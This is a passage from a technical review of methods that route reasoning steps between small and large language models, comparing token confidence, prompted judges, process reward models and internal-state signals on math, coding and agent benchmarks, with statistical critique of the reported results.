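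| Models and tasks | Judge | STEER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, mathematics | −1.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, mathematics | +0.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemma 3, other reasoning | −4.9 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5, other reasoning | −3.7 | +1.2 |

STEER beats the coin toss every time, by a small margin. The judge does no better than the coin toss on mathematics and clearly worse on the other tasks. The published totals seem to omit the tokens the judge reads, and counting them would make its results look even worse. A stepwise router can do worse than a coin toss because it uses tokens on drafts it discards, and because one bad step from the small model can spoil a solution that the large model would have got right.

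### How much could be chance

Lee and colleagues report in their abstract that STEER was 20% more accurate on AIME than the large model alone, with 48% less computation. The 20% is a relative gain, from 8.33% to 10.0% with the Qwen pair. This probably means 12 solved problems instead of 10, because four years of AIME contain 120 problems and every AIME score in the results is a multiple of 1/120, as expected from a single run. The standard error of that difference is about 4.5 problems, so the result is good evidence that STEER saves computation but not that it improves accuracy. With Gemma, the large model solved 21 problems, STEER 19 and the judge 18.

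The results on MATH-500 are more informative. With Gemma, STEER solved 30 more problems than the judge, about 2.5 times the standard error. With Qwen, it solved 11 more, which is less than one standard error.

The 12 comparisons together are better evidence than any one of them. If the two systems were equally good, STEER would lead in at least 10 of the 11 untied comparisons only about once in 170 tries. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because both pairs of models answered questions from the same benchmarks.

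Choosing the thresholds may also have inflated the scores. For each router, Lee and colleagues tried thresholds 0.1 apart and kept the best one, and they describe no separate set of problems for this search. At an accuracy of 10% on 120 problems, a score has a standard error of 2.7 points. If nine thresholds were equally good and their results were independent, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller, because neighbouring thresholds produce similar results on the same problems.

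This bias raises the scores of STEER and the judge but not those of the two models working alone, which have no threshold to choose. It therefore casts more doubt on STEER's lead over the large model and the coin toss than on its lead over the judge.

When STEER fitted its bell curves to smaller groups of problems instead of the whole benchmark at once, its accuracy on MATH-500 with Gemma was still about 4 points above the judge's.

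### Other differences between the systems

These results support using STEER instead of SpecReason with small models like these. They are weaker evidence for the general claim about prompting, because the two systems also differ in which model assesses the step. A system that used the probabilities behind the large model's ratings might have done better or worse than STEER.

The timing also differs, since SpecReason rewrites the current step and STEER reassigns the next one. STEER therefore discards fewer drafts, which could explain some of its savings even if both signals ranked the steps equally well.

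The judges, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, were also much weaker than the 32-billion-parameter models for which Pan and colleagues designed SpecReason. Lee and colleagues excluded the mathematical Qwen models from the other tasks because the quality of their text degraded on those tasks. Models this specialised may also be poor at following an instruction to rate a step from 0 to 9. Pan and colleagues had already found that a judge that was worse at following instructions needed a higher threshold.

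### A judge that accepted almost everything

Si and colleagues ran both systems on GSM8K with the same Qwen math models. Of the published results, theirs most clearly favor token confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 85.2% | 0.97 |
| Large model alone | 94.6% | 4.42 |
| SpecReason | 85.2% | 1.03 |
| STEER | 94.4% | 2.66 |

STEER nearly matched the large model with 60% of its computation. Choosing between the models at random would have scored about 90% with the same computation. SpecReason was as accurate as the small model and used only 6% more computation. Even if all of that extra computation went to rewriting by the large model, the large model would have written about 1% of what it writes alone. The judge therefore seems to have accepted almost every draft.

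It is odd that a search for the best threshold ended there, since the strictest setting would have the large model write every step and reach about 94.6%. Nearly all the drafts may have received the top score, so that no threshold could separate them. Or the search may have favoured accuracy per unit of cost, on which SpecReason did far better than STEER because its cost was so low.

The result was very different when GPT-4.1-mini replaced the larger Qwen model as the judge. SpecReason was then slightly more accurate than STEER on GSM8K. The near-total acceptance in the table is therefore a failure of one judge or one threshold, and shows little about judges in general.

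Si and colleagues also report results on MATH-500 and Omni-MATH, but their figures for the two models alone, SpecReason and STEER probably come from Lee and colleagues' paper, so they do not independently replicate its findings. The accuracy and computation figures are identical in the two papers to the last digit. Both papers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so separate runs would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers. GSM8K is therefore probably Si and colleagues' only new comparison between the two signals on open models.

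### First-token entropy with reasoning models

Zeng and colleagues tested GlimpRouter against SpecReason with models trained for long reasoning. Their weakest small model was DeepSeek's R1-1.5B, which they paired with R1-32B.

| Test | Small model alone | Large model alone | Random routing | Judge | GlimpRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 25.8% | 57.5% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 51.7% |
| AIME25 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 28.3% | 31.7% | 39.2% |
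| GPQA | 15.9% | 61.6% | 46.5% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 15.1% | 52.4% | 37.1% | 38.1% | 45.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 20.3% | 46.9% | 33.7% | 38.3% | 43.6% |

GlimpRouter beat the judge on all five tests, by an average of 5.4 points, and was faster on all five. The judge beat random routing by an average of 3.7 points but was slower than random routing. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many steps the large model wrote in this comparison. GlimpRouter doesn't have to discard a draft when it escalates, so it may have escalated more often than the judge and still finished sooner.

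For its main pair, which used the stronger Qwen3-4B as the small model, the paper does report the share of steps that the large model wrote. This allows a comparison of settings where that share was similar.

| Test | GlimpRouter: share, accuracy, seconds | Judge: share, accuracy, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 44%, 61.7%, 160 | 48%, 61.7%, 220 |
| AIME25 | 45%, 55.0%, 181 | 51%, 51.7%, 249 |
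| LiveCodeBench v5 | 37%, 54.6%, 160 | 32%, 53.6%, 185 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37%, 48.3%, 160 | 37%, 47.6%, 189 |

GlimpRouter's advantage in accuracy is small. Its largest lead, on AIME25, is 4 correct answers out of 120. Its advantage in time is much larger, at 14 to 27%, and probably comes mostly from avoiding discarded drafts.

This comparison avoids one of the problems with STEER's comparison, because both routers decide which model writes the current step. They still differ in timing, since GlimpRouter decides before the step is drafted and the judge decides afterwards.

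Zeng and colleagues' average-entropy variant matches SpecReason's timing more closely because it also decides after the small model has written a full draft. It scored 58.3% on AIME24, compared with 57.5% for the judge at its usual threshold. The judge scored higher on AIME25, by 49.2% to 46.7%, and led by less than half a percentage point on the two programming tests.

The judge achieved this with fewer escalations on AIME. It sent 12 to 14% of the steps to the large model, while the entropy variant sent a share similar to GlimpRouter's 26 to 27%. So average token confidence was no better than the judge when the timing was the same. GlimpRouter's lead seems to come from measuring entropy at the first token and deciding before the step is drafted, rather than from a general advantage of probabilities over written scores.

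There are some reasons for caution. Zeng and colleagues chose the threshold for their main results based on how it balanced accuracy and time, apparently on the test problems. The 8,192-token limit probably helped both routers relative to the large model. Two of GlimpRouter's AIME accuracies at stricter thresholds, 63.67% and 55.67%, can't be averages of four runs on 30 problems, so some settings may have had a different number of runs.

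### Escalating when confidence is high

TrigReason, which Zhao and colleagues built as an alternative to SpecReason, calls the large model when the small model's token confidence is unusually high, the opposite of STEER's approach. A token counts as high-confidence if the small model gave it a probability above about 0.95. With R1-1.5B as the small model, the large model rewrites any step in which more than 85% of the tokens are high-confidence.

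Zhao and colleagues argue that when a step is beyond a small model's ability, the model often reproduces a familiar pattern with high confidence. They found such highly confident steps in 88 of 93 solutions with clear errors (94.6%). Only 38.1% of all steps were that confident.

Those two percentages aren't comparable if the first counts solutions with at least one confident step, as the paper's appendix suggests. If 38.1% of steps are confident and they occur independently, a six-step solution has a 94% chance of containing one. The solutions in this study were much longer, so the first percentage would be high even if confidence had nothing to do with errors.

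TrigReason nevertheless matched SpecReason's accuracy on AIME24, AIME25 and GPQA across four pairs of models. The small model's share of the tokens was 1.7 to 4.8 times as large with TrigReason as with SpecReason. With R1-1.5B and QwQ-32B on AIME24, for example, it was 61% with TrigReason and 36% with SpecReason. Zhao and colleagues ran each question 16 times, so these results are more stable than those from a single run.

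This result isn't due to the confidence rule alone. The large model also writes the first 20 steps of every solution, and takes over for one step when several of the small model's steps in a row contain hesitation words such as "wait" or "hmm".

| Setting on AIME24 | Steps that activated a trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 39% | 29.6% |
| Confidence rule stricter, at 95% of tokens | 25% | 26.3% |
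| Large model writes only 10 opening steps | 36% | 27.5% |
| No response to hesitation | 34% | 23.3% |

Making the confidence rule stricter lowered the score by 3 points, but it also reduced the large model's share of the work. Without a test that escalates the same number of steps at random, the drop doesn't show that high confidence identifies the right steps. Responding to hesitation affected fewer than 5% of the steps and accounted for 6 points, so hesitation seems to be the more valuable signal.

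STEER escalates when confidence is low and TrigReason when it is high, yet both compare well with SpecReason. One possible reason is that errors occur at both extremes. A small model may be unsure how to continue, or it may confidently repeat a common mistake like the £50 answer in the shirt problem. Or the judge may be a weak enough baseline for either rule to match it. Neither paper reverses its own rule as a control, which would be an easy way to tell the two explanations apart.

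Zhao and colleagues' other results suggest that the judge is weak. Over all 30 AIME24 problems, QwQ-32B rejected 56.8% of the steps drafted by R1-1.5B and 53.4% of its own. With a useful quality score, the rejection rates for steps from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one should differ by more than 3.4 percentage points.

The problem persisted with a much larger judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, served as SpecReason's large model, it often gave high scores to weak or incomplete steps, and accuracy fell. A stricter threshold might have recovered some of the loss. With the same large model, TrigReason had the small model generate 59% of the tokens, and its accuracy was 2.5 points lower than that of the large model alone.

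Both systems fell behind the large model as Zhao and colleagues raised the token limit from 2,000 to 32,000. Comparisons at 8,192 tokens may therefore show which router is better but overstate how well either one replaces the large model.

### The same drafts with different signals

*Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the signal, though its tasks are outside mathematics. It studied agents that operate websites and phones from screenshots. At each step, an agent writes a few sentences of reasoning and chooses an action, such as a tap. The small model was Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters, and the large one had 8 billion.

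In one test, Mao and colleagues compared two signals on AndroidControl, a set of phone tasks, keeping everything else the same. The small model wrote one draft per step, and the large model replaced it if the signal was too low. One signal, step confidence, was the draft's average token log-probability. The other was the probability the large model gave to the verdict that the action was right. Each step was scored separately, with the correct earlier actions supplied, so the expected accuracy of random routing can be calculated directly from the accuracy of the two models, 32.4% and 48.8%.

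| Signal | Steps the large model wrote | Accuracy | Random routing at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step confidence | 18% | 33.7% | 35.4% |
| Step confidence | 35% | 35.6% | 38.1% |
| Large model's verdict probability | 21% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| Large model's verdict probability | 32% | 41.7% | 37.6% |

Here the large model's assessment is clearly better than step confidence, which is no better than chance. Fluent reasoning can lead to a tap in the wrong place, and word probabilities give little information about whether the action fits the screen. Mao and colleagues did not test STEER's signal, which uses raw logits and, in mathematical problems, leaves out most ordinary words.

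The judge made better choices but saved too little time to be worthwhile. At the 21% setting, the system was only 1.04 times as fast as the large model alone. Choosing steps at random before drafting could give 93% of them to the large model in the same average time, and would score about 47.6%.

In another test, Mao and colleagues compared several assessors on the same drafts. The small model wrote four candidates for each step, and the assessor picked the one it scored highest. If that score was below a threshold, the large model wrote the step instead. Mao and colleagues set the thresholds on separate development tasks so that each assessor would send about the same share of steps to the large model.

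| Assessor | Mind2Web | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (2 billion), checking its own candidates | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| Large model (8 billion), written grade from 0 to 9 | 62.8% | 44.2% |
| Large model (8 billion), verdict probability | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| Separate 32-billion-parameter model, verdict probability | 66.6% | 49.0% |

The second and third rows use the same assessor but different forms of signal. The verdict probability did 2.5 points better than the written grade on Mind2Web (45 of 1,795 steps) and one step worse on AndroidControl. The prompts also differed, since the assessor had to give a grade in one and a yes or no in the other. The form of the signal may therefore matter, but not consistently.

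Changing the assessor from the small model to the 32-billion-parameter one had a larger effect, adding 11.6 points on Mind2Web and 7.3 on AndroidControl.

Skill at the task seems to matter more in an assessor than its size or whether it wrote the step. On a household-robot test with an older model family, the 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate alone than the 7-billion-parameter model it was paired with (69.7% to 67.9%). Routing by the smaller model's check of its own candidates also reached higher accuracy (72.9%) than routing by the larger model's verdict (67.6%), with a similar share of steps escalated.

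These findings may not carry over to mathematics. An agent's judge can compare a proposed tap with a screenshot, while a judge of a mathematical step often has to redo the reasoning. Scoring each step with the correct history also removes the effect of earlier errors, and those errors are a large part of what makes a long solution difficult.

### An experiment that would isolate the signal

A cleaner test would fill all four cells of the earlier table by testing each model as the assessor, with both written scores and probabilities as signals. An experimenter would first collect steps drafted by one small model, then use the same prompt to have both models rate every step with a digit from 0 to 9.

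Each rating gives two signals at once. The written signal is the digit itself. The probability signal is the average digit, weighted by the probability p(d) that the model gives to each one:

E = Σ d · p(d)

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to 7, 0.4 to 2 and 0.1 to 9. The most likely digit is 7, but the average is 5.2. If it assigns 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 8, the most likely digit is still 7, but the average is 7.1. Comparing the digits with the averages would show what information is lost by using only the digit, since the assessor, prompt and draft are the same. Step confidence would be a fifth signal, computed from the draft without any prompt.

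The next task is to measure whether escalating each step to the large model would have helped. From the same point in the solution, the small model would finish the problem several times after its own draft of the step and several times after the large model's version. The gain is how much more often it reaches the right answer after the large model's version. With 16 attempts on each side, 1,000 steps would require 32,000 completions. That would take a lot of compute, but it measures the quantity a router needs, which labels of right and wrong steps do not.

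The experimenter could then rank the steps by each signal, escalate the worst 30%, and compare the average gain with the gain from escalating a random 30%. This would keep the models, the timing and the share of escalated steps the same.

Live runs would still be necessary, because one escalation can change the value of the next. They should use thresholds chosen on other problems and a token limit high enough for the large model to finish. They should also count every token that either model reads and include random routing at the same rate as a baseline. Running each signal twice, once to replace the current step and once to reassign the next, would show how much of STEER's advantage over SpecReason comes from timing.

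The number of problems also matters. If two routers get different results on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 5.8 percentage points with 30 problems, 1.4 with 500 and 0.7 with 2,000. Most differences between published routers are between 1 and 6 points, so one year of AIME, which has 30 problems, is too small to detect them reliably. Running the same 30 problems many times reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers but not from the choice of problems.

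## Signals that combine or replace the two

A router can read probabilities from a judgement as well as from a draft. To compute a verdict probability, Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, divide the probability of all the tokens that mean "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no":

P(yes) = Σ p(yes tokens) / (Σ p(yes tokens) + Σ p(no tokens))

Suppose a model gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "yes", 0.15 to "No" and the rest to unrelated tokens. The verdict probability is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

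### Small-model checks with a large-model backstop

In ConfSpec, Liu and He's two-stage version of Lookahead Reasoning, the small model drafts up to five steps and then compares each one with the large model's version. If the probability of the small model's verdict is below 0.9, the large model makes the comparison instead. Otherwise, the small model's verdict stands, whether it is yes or no.

Liu and He argue that comparing two steps is usually easier than writing one, so a small model can do it reliably when it is confident. They tested this on MATH-500, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the large model's. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct in 56% of all comparisons. It gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 61% of comparisons, and 81% of those confident verdicts were correct. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was correct in 71% of all comparisons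 and confident in 85% of them, and 87% of its confident verdicts were correct.

Some of these figures look wrong. If the Qwen3 model was confident in 85% of cases and correct in 87% of those, it was correct in at least 74% of all cases, more than the reported 71%. The DeepSeek figures imply that the model was correct in only 17% of the cases where it was unsure, far worse than guessing. Accuracy on final answers is better evidence. The table shows results for the DeepSeek pair, with speed relative to the large model alone.

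| Who compares the steps | AIME24 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 35.9%, 2.34× | 60.9%, 2.17× |
| Small model, then large below 0.8 | 49.4%, 1.94× | 72.6%, 1.83× |
| Small model, then large below 0.9 | 68.8%, 1.73× | 81.5%, 1.68× |
| Small model, then large below 0.95 | 68.5%, 1.54× | 81.7%, 1.56× |
| Large model only | 68.8%, 1.42× | 81.8%, 1.42× |

The large model alone scored 68.5% on AIME24, so the cascade with a threshold of 0.9 lost no accuracy on that benchmark. Checking with the small model alone nearly halved the score. Reducing the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lowered the AIME24 score by 19 points for a modest gain in speed, so the threshold needs to be chosen carefully. A threshold of 0.9 also worked for the Qwen3 pair, which scored 79.8% on AIME24, compared with 80.2% for its large model.

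Accuracy held up even though 19% of the confident verdicts disagreed with the large model's. Some of those verdicts probably rejected good drafts, which only added time. Others may have accepted drafts that differed from the large model's version but were still sound.

Like Lookahead Reasoning, ConfSpec mainly saves time, since the large model still writes a version of every drafted step. It does not always save more time than simpler methods. With the Qwen3 pair, ConfSpec averaged 1.30 times the large model's speed, while a basic form of speculative decoding reached 1.37 times with no loss of accuracy. Combining the two methods gave 1.65 times.

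### Averaging a judge's digits

A router that already uses a judge can replace the most likely digit with the probability-weighted average, E, described earlier. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for this because the most likely digit leaves out the judge's uncertainty.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested averaging with four judges. In the setting closest to SpecReason's, a judge rated two responses separately from 1 to 9. Its judgment counted as right if the response that people preferred got the higher score, and as half right if the scores tied. Across this and two other settings, averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On reasoning questions, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 17.1.

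Most of the improvement seems to come from breaking ties. Llama's most likely digits tied on 35% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, and averaging picked the right response in 69% of those. A tie earns half credit, so raising that credit to 0.69 on 35% of pairs adds 6.7 percentage points, nearly all of Llama's 7.1-point improvement. The same calculation accounts for 3.7 of GPT-4o's 4.0 points. This is encouraging for routing, because a threshold can't separate steps with equal scores. Using a finer scale was a less reliable way to reduce ties. With scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, and Llama's fell only to 24%.

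Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the average when the judge gives some weight to much worse scores. They subtract the lower semi-deviation, which measures spread below the mean:

s = √(Σ p(d) · max(E − d, 0)²)

In the earlier example, where a judge gives probabilities of 0.5 to a score of 7, 0.4 to 2 and 0.1 to 9, E is 5.2 and s is 2.0, so the adjusted score is 3.2. If the judge instead gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 8, the score falls only from 7.1 to 7.0. The adjustment suits a router when keeping a bad step is worse than rewriting a good one, but in these tests it improved results by at most 0.6 points and once lowered them by 0.1.

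Averaging often worked less well when the judge first wrote a brief explanation. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, because the judge put most of its probability on one digit after explaining. Pandit and colleagues found that more reasoning helped judges, but their judges used long reasoning to find mathematical errors. SpecReason's judge writes its digit with no explanation, so averaging would add almost no computation.

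*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that averaging usually beats taking the most likely score, although the best range of scores varied between judges and datasets. In all these studies, the judges rate whole responses. The closest evidence for routing comes from Mao and colleagues' web and phone tasks. Using a verdict probability instead of a written grade helped on one set of tasks and made no difference on the other.

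### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) can replace the prompted judge. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RSD, which works like SpecReason except that a PRM scores each draft from 0 to 1. The large model rewrites drafts that score below 0.7.

Liao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of rewriting, a threshold gives the highest expected PRM score. In the proof, the best threshold can change from one point in a solution to the next, but their system uses 0.7 throughout. Because the proof only maximises the PRM's score, it doesn't show what happens when the PRM is wrong.

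One control, which many routing papers omit, accepted drafts with a fixed probability regardless of their scores. At similar cost, it was less accurate than every rule that used the PRM, so the scores helped to choose which steps to rewrite.

The table compares RSD with the large model alone, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM and a threshold of 0.7.

| Small and large model | MATH-500: large alone → RSD | GSM8K: large alone → RSD |
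|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 85.6% → 88.0% | 95.8% → 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 83.2% → 84.6% | 95.7% → 95.5% |
| General Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 77.4% → 75.0% | 92.0% → 93.3% |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 49.4% → 50.4% | 83.9% → 85.4% |

RSD matched or beat the large model with the mathematical Qwen models, but scored 2.4 points lower than the large model on MATH-500 with the general ones. In a rerun, *From Tokens to Steps* found that RSD trailed the general Qwen model by 1.2 to 4.4 points on all four of the paper's benchmarks. One likely reason is that this PRM was trained on the mathematical Qwen models, as Si and colleagues point out, so it may misjudge steps from other models.

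That can't be the whole explanation, since RSD did no worse than the large Llama model on any of the four benchmarks in the rerun. But the large Llama model is weak at competition mathematics, which makes it easier to match. An operator should test a PRM on drafts from the small model whose work it will score.

PRMs are also mostly limited to mathematics. For general instructions, Liao and colleagues substituted a reward model trained to score complete answers. RSD's responses won 18.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 7.1% for the small model and 24.5% for the large one. The small model wrote 65% of the tokens. Mixing the two models' answers at random in that proportion would have won about 13%, so even this substitute did better than chance.

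RSD's reported savings are probably overstated. Liao and colleagues report that RSD with the 7B and 72B models uses 4.4 times fewer operations than the large model alone, and they say this includes the PRM. But they also report a saving when the PRM and the large model both have 7 billion parameters. A PRM of that size needs as much arithmetic to read the drafts as the large model would need to write them, so their total seems to count only one token per scored step. Counting every token the PRM reads would reduce 4.4 to roughly 3, and counting the text the large model has to read would reduce it further.

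TRIM's simplest version uses the same kind of threshold, but Kapoor and colleagues aim to limit the number of tokens the large model writes. To test how much a PRM helps AutoMix, the router for whole questions, they also replaced the small model's check of its own answer with PRM scores. To compare routers, they divided the accuracy gained over the small model by the number of tokens the large model wrote, then calculated how far this exceeded the same ratio for the large model alone.

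On MATH-500, PRM scores raised AutoMix's accuracy gain per large-model token from 12% above that of the large model alone to 95% above it. On AIME, the figure rose only from 0.04% to 7%, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to less reliable scores on harder problems. The comparison also replaced a 3-billion-parameter general model with a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, so the gains reflect both a better assessor and a different way of reading its assessment.

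Stepwise routing with the same PRM did much better still, scoring 4.75 on MATH-500 with a simple threshold.

Kapoor and colleagues had no suitable PRM for science questions, so they prompted the large model to score steps from 0 to 9. On GPQA, the system needed 62% of the large model's tokens to close 95% of the accuracy gap. At the strictest threshold, it scored 45.0%, compared with 41.9% for Qwen3-32B alone. However, Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% in Liu and He's tests, which allowed much longer reasoning, so the 41.9% baseline is far below the model's best performance.

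### Whether a solution can still be rescued

A threshold treats two steps with the same score alike, even if one follows sound reasoning and the other follows an earlier mistake. TRIM's most elaborate router tries to distinguish these cases by treating PRM scores as noisy evidence and keeping a probability for each of the three hidden states in the table below.

Suppose the router starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three states. The second column below gives an invented chance of a low score now after high scores earlier, and the fourth gives the chance of low scores both now and earlier. Multiplying each chance by its state's starting probability, then rescaling each column's results to sum to 1, gives the updated probabilities.

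| Hidden state | Chance of low now, high earlier | Updated probability | Chance of low now, low earlier | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps right | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Only latest step wrong | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Earlier step wrong | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.59 |

The latest step has a low score in both cases. In the first, the solution can probably still be rescued, and a rewrite is likely to be worth the tokens it uses. In the second, the solution has probably failed already, and the router may save the large model's tokens for another problem.

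Kapoor and colleagues used ProcessBench, where people had labelled the steps, to learn how PRM scores behave in each state. The router also needs each model's chance of writing a correct next step, but it doesn't need new labelled steps for every pair of models. Planning software can calculate a new policy for a different budget in seconds.

Their other advanced router is a small neural network trained by trial and error. Its inputs are the current PRM score, the lowest earlier score, and the step's length and position. During training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and loses λ for each token that the large model writes. With λ at 0.0003, a 100-token rewrite reduces the reward by 0.03, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points.

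The table shows how many large-model tokens each router used to close 95% of the accuracy gap, as a share of the tokens the large model would write alone.

| Router | MATH-500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| AutoMix, small model checks itself | 91% | 99% |
| AutoMix, PRM scores | 54% | 81% |
| TRIM, threshold | 25% | 43% |
| TRIM, trained network | 17% | 38% |
| TRIM, hidden states | 18% | 28% |

The two advanced routers needed over 80% fewer large-model tokens on MATH-500. Planning with hidden states helped most on AIME, where PRM scores are less reliable and wasted rewrites are more likely.

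The trained network also worked better than the threshold when the PRM was faulty. Kapoor and colleagues made the PRM's scores noisy by formatting its input incorrectly. On OlympiadBench, the threshold then needed 83% of the large model's tokens to close 95% of the gap, while a network trained on the noisy scores needed 45%. With normal scores, both needed less than half of the tokens, although the network in that test was trained on different problems.

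These percentages don't count the text that the large model reads. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that including it would raise the figures by about a fifth, which would bring the trained network's 17% on MATH-500 to 21%. But the increase could be larger, because most of what the large model reads is text it didn't write. If reading counts for 10 to 15% as much as writing, reading the remaining 83% of a solution adds 8 to 12 percentage points, bringing the total to about 26 to 30%. The saving would still be large. Routing also reduced measured time. On MATH-500, a 32-billion-parameter model alone took 17.1 seconds per problem, while threshold routing with a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 6.2 to 12.1 seconds, including the PRM.

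Si and colleagues' router uses STEER's step confidence, the step's position and length, and whether the step contains the final answer. Some versions also use an estimate of the problem's difficulty. A three-layer network with 64 units per layer turns these inputs into a probability of escalating. The router does not use a PRM at run time.

Training adjusts the network and its threshold together, with the goal of failing on at most 2% of the problems that the large model solves. GPT-4o-mini checks individual steps during training only, so the method still needs a judge before deployment. The operator can set a target accuracy directly instead of searching for a threshold that produces it.

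The next table compares this router with STEER and RSD, using the Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy and the number of operations per problem, in trillions.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 94.6%, 4.42 | 79.6%, 9.10 | 28.2%, 13.56 |
| STEER | 94.4%, 2.66 | 79.6%, 6.38 | 28.3%, 9.16 |
| RSD | 94.4%, 2.27 | 79.8%, 4.56 | 30.0%, 8.54 |
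| Trained router | 94.5%, 2.03 | 82.8%, 5.34 | 29.1%, 8.24 |

On GSM8K, the trained router matched STEER's accuracy with 24% less computation, although both rely on the same confidence score. The router's extra inputs, its training or both must have helped, but Si and colleagues don't test them separately. RSD's totals seem to exclude the PRM's computation, so the trained router probably saves more computation relative to RSD than the totals show.

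### Signals from inside the models

A small model can be confident in a step that has little connection to the problem. SpecGuard, the system in *From Tokens to Steps*, tries to detect this by checking how much each token depends on the question and the earlier steps. It multiplies the model's attention weights across its last three layers, which gives an estimate of each earlier token's influence on the new one. The grounding score g is the lowest value for any token in the step. SpecGuard rescales g and the lowest token log-probability ℓ to run from 0 to 1, then combines them:

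score = 0.3ℓ + 0.7g

The large model rewrites any step that scores below 0.7. A step with high confidence (ℓ = 0.9) but poor grounding (g = 0.6) scores 0.69, so the large model rewrites it.

The full system also samples 16 drafts of each step and scores the one most similar to the others. The table shows the separate effects of sampling and grounding for the same two Qwen2.5-Math models.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
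|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 83.0% | 94.7% |
| Large model, majority vote | 84.9% | 95.2% |
| RSD | 82.4% | 94.4% |
| SpecGuard, one draft | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| SpecGuard, 16 drafts, log-probability only | 83.2% | 94.5% |
| SpecGuard, 16 drafts | 85.4% | 95.8% |

Adding the grounding score to log-probability raised accuracy by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.3 points on GSM8K. With only one draft, SpecGuard beat the large model by less than a point on both tests. Sampling more drafts accounts for much of the rest of its lead on MATH-500, but writing 16 drafts of a step with a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes over three times as much arithmetic as writing the step once with a 7-billion-parameter model.

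A well-grounded step can also be wrong. The wrong answer in the shirt problem, that the price returns to £50, draws heavily on the numbers in the question. It could get a high grounding score as well as high token probabilities.

The large model's probabilities offer another signal. Liao and colleagues describe, but did not test, a rule that accepts a draft step with a probability based on how likely the large model was to write it compared with the small model. Like speculative decoding, this rule can reject a good step because of its wording. In a pilot study, *Beyond Tokens* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of about 20,000 pairs of steps from a small and a large model had the same meaning. Ordinary speculative decoding would have rejected at least one token in 57% of those matching pairs.

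Dong and colleagues' system, SemanticSpec, estimates the probability of a step's meaning instead. To create training data, they had each model continue the same partial solution 20 times and used a language model to group continuations that implied each other. If 12 of the 20 meant the same thing, that meaning got a probability of 0.6. They then trained a small network for each model to predict this probability from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes as it processes the step.

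SemanticSpec accepts a draft step with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the large and small models' predicted probabilities for the step's meaning. Speculative decoding uses the same rule, but SemanticSpec doesn't reproduce the large model's behaviour exactly, because after a rejection the large model writes a new step from its usual distribution, without the correction that speculative decoding applies. Suppose the next step could have one of two meanings, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under the small model and 0.4 and 0.6 under the large one. The system accepts the first meaning half the time and the second every time, so it rejects 40% of drafts. The first meaning therefore enters the solution with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.56, which is between the two models' values.

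With DeepSeek's R1-1.5B as the small model, SemanticSpec was on average 2.7 times as fast as R1-32B and 2.1 times as fast as QwQ-32B, with average accuracy losses of 4.9% and 3.9%. Replacing the predicted probabilities with random numbers lowered accuracy for R1-32B on AIME24 from 55.3% to 47.0%, even though the large model's share of the tokens rose from 12% to 28%.

The comparison with ordinary speculative decoding is harder to trust. Dong and colleagues report that, with R1-32B, SemanticSpec was 17.3% more accurate than speculative decoding. But speculative decoding should be as accurate as the large model, and SemanticSpec was less accurate than the large model, so something in the setup must have put speculative decoding at a disadvantage.

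Running the predictors adds less than 0.4% to the total time. Preparing them took about 12 hours, most of it spent generating continuations, and an operator would have to repeat this for a new pair of models. The predictors transferred fairly well between subjects. Those trained on science questions scored 53.3% on AIME24, compared with 55.3% for those trained on mathematics.

Gulati and Wunder found weaker transfer when they trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right. The probe reads a model's activations just before the model writes "yes" or "no" to judge its own complete answer. They compared the probe with the verdict probability from the same prompt, using three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. When they reviewed the 5% of answers with the lowest scores, the probe caught more of the errors than the verdict probability did in all six tests, by 1.3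 to 22.5 percentage points.

AUROC can hide this kind of advantage. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, they prove that

average share of errors caught = w/2 + (1 − w) · AUROC

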